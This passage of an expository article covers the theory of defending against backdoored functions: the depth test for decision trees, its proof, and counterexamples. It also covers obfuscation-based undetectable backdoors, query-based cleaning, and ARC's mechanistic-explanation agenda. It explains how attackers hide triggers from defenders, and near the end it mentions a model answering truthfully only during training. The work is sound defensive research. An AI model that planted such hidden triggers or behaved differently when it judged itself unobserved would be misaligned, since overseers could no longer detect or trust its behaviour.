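The attacker has two other ways to change the output at the trigger. It can remove the special case from f, but this works only if the trigger is a, which has probability at most ε for a valid backdoor. It can also switch to a different key K, but a count like the one above, with a larger N, shows that this rarely gives a valid backdoor, even when the new function has its own special case.

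In this simple mechanistic defense, the defender checks whether f' produces its output on x' through a hard-coded exception, without trying to predict what f would have returned. Learning is therefore not always the best way to defend a class, even when the attacker has valid backdoors to choose from.

### Natural classes and the limits of defense

Christiano and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived" and see a central challenge for further research in finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. In Question 7.1, they propose a candidate, the class of Boolean circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. These circuits compute the same functions as Boolean formulas of polynomial size.

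Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that no efficient algorithm can learn this class if it is hard to compute cube roots modulo the product of two large unknown primes. Shallow circuits with the right secret numbers built in can compute bits of such cube roots from suitably prepared inputs. Anyone can generate labeled examples by cubing random numbers, so an efficient learner could use them to compute cube roots efficiently, contradicting the assumption. Servedio credits Kearns and Valiant with the first hardness results of this kind, which apply whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes.

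Whether the class is efficiently defendable under reasonable hardness assumptions also appears to be open as of early December 2026. If it is defendable, defense would be possible without learning for a class that researchers already study for other reasons.

The class of polynomial-size circuits with no limit on depth is probably not efficiently defendable. Theorem 5.5 proves this on the assumption that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that if two circuits of equal size compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell their rewritten versions apart. Under these assumptions, an attacker can insert a backdoor that changes the output on a single input, and no efficient defender can detect it noticeably better than by guessing.

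## Detecting a backdoor in a decision tree from the depth of one leaf

Decision trees are a more natural class than the random functions of Theorem 5.3, and Christiano and colleagues give a very fast defense for them. A decision tree is a flowchart in which each internal node checks one input bit. Evaluation starts at the root, goes left if the bit is 0 and right if it is 1, and continues until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The size s of a tree is its number of leaves.

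Theorem 6.1 covers trees with at most s leaves, where s may grow polynomially in n. It assumes the attacker chooses the uniform distribution as D. A class that is efficiently defendable under this restriction is called efficiently uniform-defendable.

### The depth test

The defender follows x' from the root of f' to a leaf and counts the distinct variables tested along the way. This count is the depth of f' at x'. The defender rejects if 2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s and accepts otherwise.

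Under the uniform distribution, a random input reaches a leaf at depth d with probability 2⁻ᵈ, because each of the d distinct variables on the path must have the right value. Reading a variable again doesn't change this probability, so repeats don't count toward d. The defender therefore rejects exactly when x' lands in a leaf that random inputs rarely reach.

If s = 100 and δ = 0.1, the threshold δ/s is 0.001. Since 2⁻¹⁰ is about 0.00098, the defender rejects when the leaf's depth is 10 or more. The guarantee holds for ε below δ²/s², which is one in a million.

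### The proof

Suppose first that the coin selects f and a fresh input. Each leaf that leads to a rejection has probability at most δ/s, and f has at most s leaves, so the probability of a false alarm is at most δ.

Suppose the coin selects an ε-valid f* and the trigger x*. The attacker fixed f before x* was drawn at random, so the count for a fresh input also applies to x*. With probability at least 1 − δ, x* reaches a leaf of f whose probability is above δ/s.

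Consider all the inputs that agree with x* on every variable that either tree reads at x*. They follow the same two paths as x*, so f returns f(x*) on all of them and f* returns f*(x*). These values differ, so the trees disagree on the whole set, and its probability is at most ε. But the set fixes no more variables than the two depths added together, so

2^(−depth of f at x*) × 2^(−depth of f* at x*) ≤ ε < δ²/s².

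If the first factor is above δ/s, the second must be below δ/s, and the defender rejects. In both cases the defender loses with probability at most δ.

With s = 100 and δ = 0.1, the inequality requires the two depths to add up to at least 20. If f reads nine variables or fewer at the trigger, f* must read at least eleven.

The proof uses the random trigger only to show that f is probably shallow at x*. An attacker who could choose the trigger could pick one where f is deep. For example, f could return 1 only when the first 20 bits are all 1, f* could be a single leaf that always returns 0, and the trigger could be the all-ones input. The two trees differ on fewer than one input in a million, but the defender accepts f* because it has depth 0.

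### A backdoored tree on 30 bits

Let f be the decision tree that returns x₂ if x₁ = 0 and x₃ if x₁ = 1. It has four leaves, all at depth 2. After seeing the trigger x*, the attacker builds f* by replacing the leaf that x* reaches with a chain of checks on 18 more bits. If all 18 match the trigger, f* returns the opposite of f(x*). At the first mismatch, it returns what f would have returned.

The new tree has 22 leaves and depends on 20 bits of the trigger. It disagrees with f on 1,024 of the 1,073,741,824 inputs, so it is valid for ε just below one in a million. The defender rejects when given f* and x* because it counts 20 variables, and accepts when given f and a fresh input because it counts two.

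Rearranging the tree would not help the attacker. Since f has depth 2 everywhere, every tree that computes a valid f* must read at least 18 variables at the trigger.

The false alarm rate can come close to the bound of δ for other choices of f. For example, a tree with 100 leaves can have 96 of them at depth 10 and the other four at depths 1, 2, 3 and 5. About 9.4 percent of random inputs reach the 96 deep leaves, and the defender wrongly rejects all of these inputs.

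### Why the inputs must be uniform

The proof multiplies the probabilities of two leaves, which can give a badly wrong result if the bits are correlated. Suppose a fair coin sets 1,000 bits to the same value, and then one bit, chosen at random, flips. Let f return x₁. If the trigger's flipped bit is in position j, the attacker chooses an f* that returns xⱼ, or x₂ if j = 1.

The two functions disagree on the trigger, but on a random input they disagree only if the flipped bit is one of the two bits they read, which happens with probability 0.2 percent. For s = 2 and δ = 0.1, the theorem would allow any ε below 0.25 percent, so f* is valid. Both trees have depth 1, and the defender rejects only at depth 5 or more, so it misses every backdoor and wins only half the time.

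This defeats the depth test at the stated ε, but another defender can still win more than 99 percent of the time. It draws ten labeled examples, finds all the variables that match every label, and rejects if most of those variables disagree with f'(x'). When the defender holds f*, usually at least 990 variables match the labels, and nearly all of them give the original value at the trigger.

With s = 100, the same attack would need more than two million bits. A different distribution, which is not in the paper, defeats the test with only 30 bits. Let D be uniform over the 14,307,150 30-bit inputs with exactly nine 1s. Let f always return 0, and let f* return 1 when the input has a 1 in all nine positions where the trigger has a 1, and 0 otherwise. Under D, f* differs from f only on the trigger, which has probability about 0.00000007. But the trigger reaches a leaf of f* at depth only 9, so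 the defender accepts.

Here, 2⁻⁹ greatly overstates how often inputs from D reach the leaf. The defender could fix this by estimating the leaf's probability from examples. That would not help in the 1,000-bit case, since half of all inputs reach each leaf.

If the bits are independent but biased, the proof still works once the defender replaces 2^(−depth) with the actual probability of reaching the leaf. Christiano and colleagues note that the argument needs at least this much independence.

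### What "strictly easier" means

The abstract of the backdoor paper presents decision trees as a natural example for which defense is "strictly easier than learning". "Easier" here means faster. The depth test uses no examples and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

A learner needs many examples. For instance, a tree can read x₁ to x₆ and assign an arbitrary output to each of the 64 leaves. To get its error down to 10 percent, a learner needs examples from about 80 percent of these leaves, because it can only guess the outputs of the rest. That takes about 100 random examples. If drawing an example takes about as long as evaluating a tree, no learner can be as fast as the depth test.

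None of this rules out learning decision trees in polynomial time, but the best known algorithms that use only random examples take quasi-polynomial time, meaning the exponent grows slowly with the size of the problem. Servedio credits Ehrenfeucht and Haussler with a 1989 algorithm that learns trees of size s under any distribution in time n^O(log s).

The gap remains open even for uniform inputs. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, July 2026) still gives a running time of n^O(log(s/error)) for a harder version of the problem, in which labels may be noisy and the learner must notice if the inputs are unsuitable. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) cites a faster algorithm, with running time n^O(log log n), but it needs membership queries. The paper also cites hardness results, but these apply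 to learners that must output a small tree, which PAC learning does not require.

A simpler problem suggests that trees are hard to learn from random examples. A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of its n variables. If k = log₂ n, a tree with at most n leaves can compute it, so an efficient learner for polynomial-size trees would also learn these juntas.

In *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025) give the best known running time for learning a k-junta under uniform inputs as about n^(0.6k), and describe strong evidence that the exponent must grow in proportion to k. For n = 1,024 and k = 10, n^(0.6k) is about 10¹⁸, whereas evaluating such a junta as a decision tree takes at most ten steps.

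If that evidence is right, polynomial-size trees are efficiently uniform-defendable but not efficiently learnable from uniform random examples. That would make them a natural class that separates defense from learning, though only for uniform inputs.

However, Kalai and Teng showed in 2008 that trees of logarithmic depth become efficiently learnable if the bits remain independent but each bit's probability of being 1 is shifted slightly at random. For example, under uniform inputs, neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is correlated with whether the two bits differ. A slight bias in both bits creates correlations that a learner can use to identify the two bits.

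### Learning trees with membership queries

A learner that can make membership queries can efficiently learn polynomial-size trees under uniform inputs. The method represents input bits and outputs as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. A parity is the product of some set of input bits, and every function is a unique weighted sum of parities.

The function that returns 1 at a leaf of depth d and 0 elsewhere is a sum of 2ᵈ parities with weights of ±2⁻ᵈ. The magnitudes of these weights add up to 1, so the magnitudes of the weights for a tree with s leaves add up to at most s. For any γ, the squares of the weights with magnitude below γ/s therefore add up to at most γ. If the learner drops these small weights, at most s²/γ weights remain, and predicting the sign of the remaining sum gives an error on at most a fraction γ of inputs.

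The learner finds the large weights with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. It groups parities by which of the first k variables they contain, discards groups whose squared weights have a small sum, and splits each remaining group by whether its parities contain the next variable. To estimate a group's sum, the algorithm queries pairs of inputs that have independent random values in the first k bits and share random values in the rest.

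When a defender runs this learner on f', some of the answers may come from the backdoor. Voting still works because each query on its own is a uniformly random input, even though the queries in a pair are related. If one vote takes q queries, the probability that f and f* differ on any of them is at most qε. For small enough ε, the backdoor therefore doesn't affect most votes, and the rest of the voting proof is unchanged.

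Christiano and colleagues conclude from this that polynomial-size trees are "efficiently defendable", but the argument establishes only the uniform version. Servedio lists query algorithms that learn such trees under every distribution, but these may not work with voting, because they can query inputs that D never produces, where the attacker can make f* differ from f without penalty.

In the example with nine 1s, a learner could query the all-ones input and then turn off the bits one at a time. After 31 queries it would know which nine bits f* checks, although D produces none of the inputs it queried. Its vote would then match f*(x*), and the defender would miss the backdoor.

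Goldwasser and colleagues use the Goldreich–Levin algorithm in their own model, where the attacker picks the input and the defender tries to replace the suspect function with a clean one. Changing a small fraction of a function's outputs cannot change any of its weights much. So if the true function's nonzero weights are all large, the algorithm finds the same list of parities regardless of what the attacker did. The defender then estimates the weights of those parities from correctly labeled samples, which the attacker cannot influence.

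For functions of log₂ n variables, every nonzero weight is at least 2/n in absolute value, so this cleaning takes polynomial time if the suspect function's error is much smaller than 1/n². Learning the same functions from random examples alone is the junta problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues have a method for approximately linear functions on a convex region that corrects only the output at one input x*. The defender picks two points on a random line through x*, chosen so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. It evaluates the suspect function at both points and extends the line through the two values to x* to estimate the correct output. It repeats this many times and takes the median of the estimates.

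The attacker's choice of x* doesn't matter much, because the defender never relies on the suspect function's value there. The number of evaluations does not grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of samples at least proportional to n. But small errors at the two points can grow by a factor proportional to n at x*.

### Mechanistic defenses

Unlike these methods, the depth test runs f' only on x' and looks at how the tree arrives at f'(x'). Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic. The test works because a tree must read many bits to single out a rare set of inputs, and those bits all appear on the path that the trigger takes.

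Goldwasser and colleagues argue that a defender who can only query the function cannot, in general, do better than learning from random examples if the defender must succeed under every distribution. They rely on a 2009 theorem by Feldman about agnostic learning, in which the labels need not fit any function in the class.

To prove the theorem, one draws a large random sample and runs the query-based learner as if the sample were the whole distribution. Queries about points in the sample get their labels from the sample, and queries about other points can get arbitrary answers. A hypothesis that is accurate on the sample is also accurate on the original distribution, so learning does not require query access. If the suspect function has no backdoor, cleaning it amounts to learning with queries, so the same limit applies.

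The proof requires agnostic learning because the arbitrary answers may not fit any function in the class. Queries seem to help a great deal when the labels do fit a decision tree, judging by the polynomial-time algorithms in Servedio's survey. Feldman's theorem also doesn't cover a defender who can read the function's description, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a defender could do better.

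One might hope to extend the depth test to Boolean formulas by checking what each gate receives. The defender would flag x' if any gate received a pattern of 0s and 1s that random inputs rarely produce. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this approach. The original function is f = xₙ ∧ xₙ₋₁. To build the backdoored formula, start with g₁ = x₁ and then, for each i from 2 to n − 1, set

gᵢ = (gᵢ₋₁ ∨ (xₙ ∧ xᵢ)) ∧ xᵢ.

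The final value gₙ₋₁ is the output of f*. Multiplying out the brackets shows that f* is equivalent to

(x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ … ∧ xₙ₋₁) ∨ (xₙ ∧ xₙ₋₁),

so it differs from f only on the input (1, …, 1, 0).

On that input xₙ is 0, and the 1 that enters at x₁ passes through every stage to the output. On any other input with xₙ = 0, a 0 somewhere stops it. But when xₙ is 1, a new 1 can enter at any stage, so a gate often receives a 1 from the stage before. As a result, every gate receives each possible pattern with probability at least 1/8. For n = 30, the trigger is one input in about a billion, but no single gate receives an unusual pattern on it.

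In the multiplied-out version, the part x₁ ∧ … ∧ xₙ₋₁ equals 1 on the trigger and on only one other input, so the anomaly is easy to see. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that a defender might first rewrite the formula, but they give no general method. A backdoor in a decision tree can't be hidden this way. If the tree for f reads x₃₀ first, the trigger reaches a leaf at depth 1, so any tree for f* must read at least 29 of the 30 bits on the trigger.

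ARC has since focused its research on mechanistic explanations of neural networks. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post announcing Paul Christiano's return as executive director, describes a plan to explain how a network produces its behavior in training, use the explanation to predict its behavior on other inputs, and use those predictions to improve training. One aim is to predict when a model's accuracy would fall, for example because it answers truthfully only when it classifies its input as part of training.

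The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior itself, so an automated search could do it. Christiano thinks the second has a less than 50 percent chance of being true. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.
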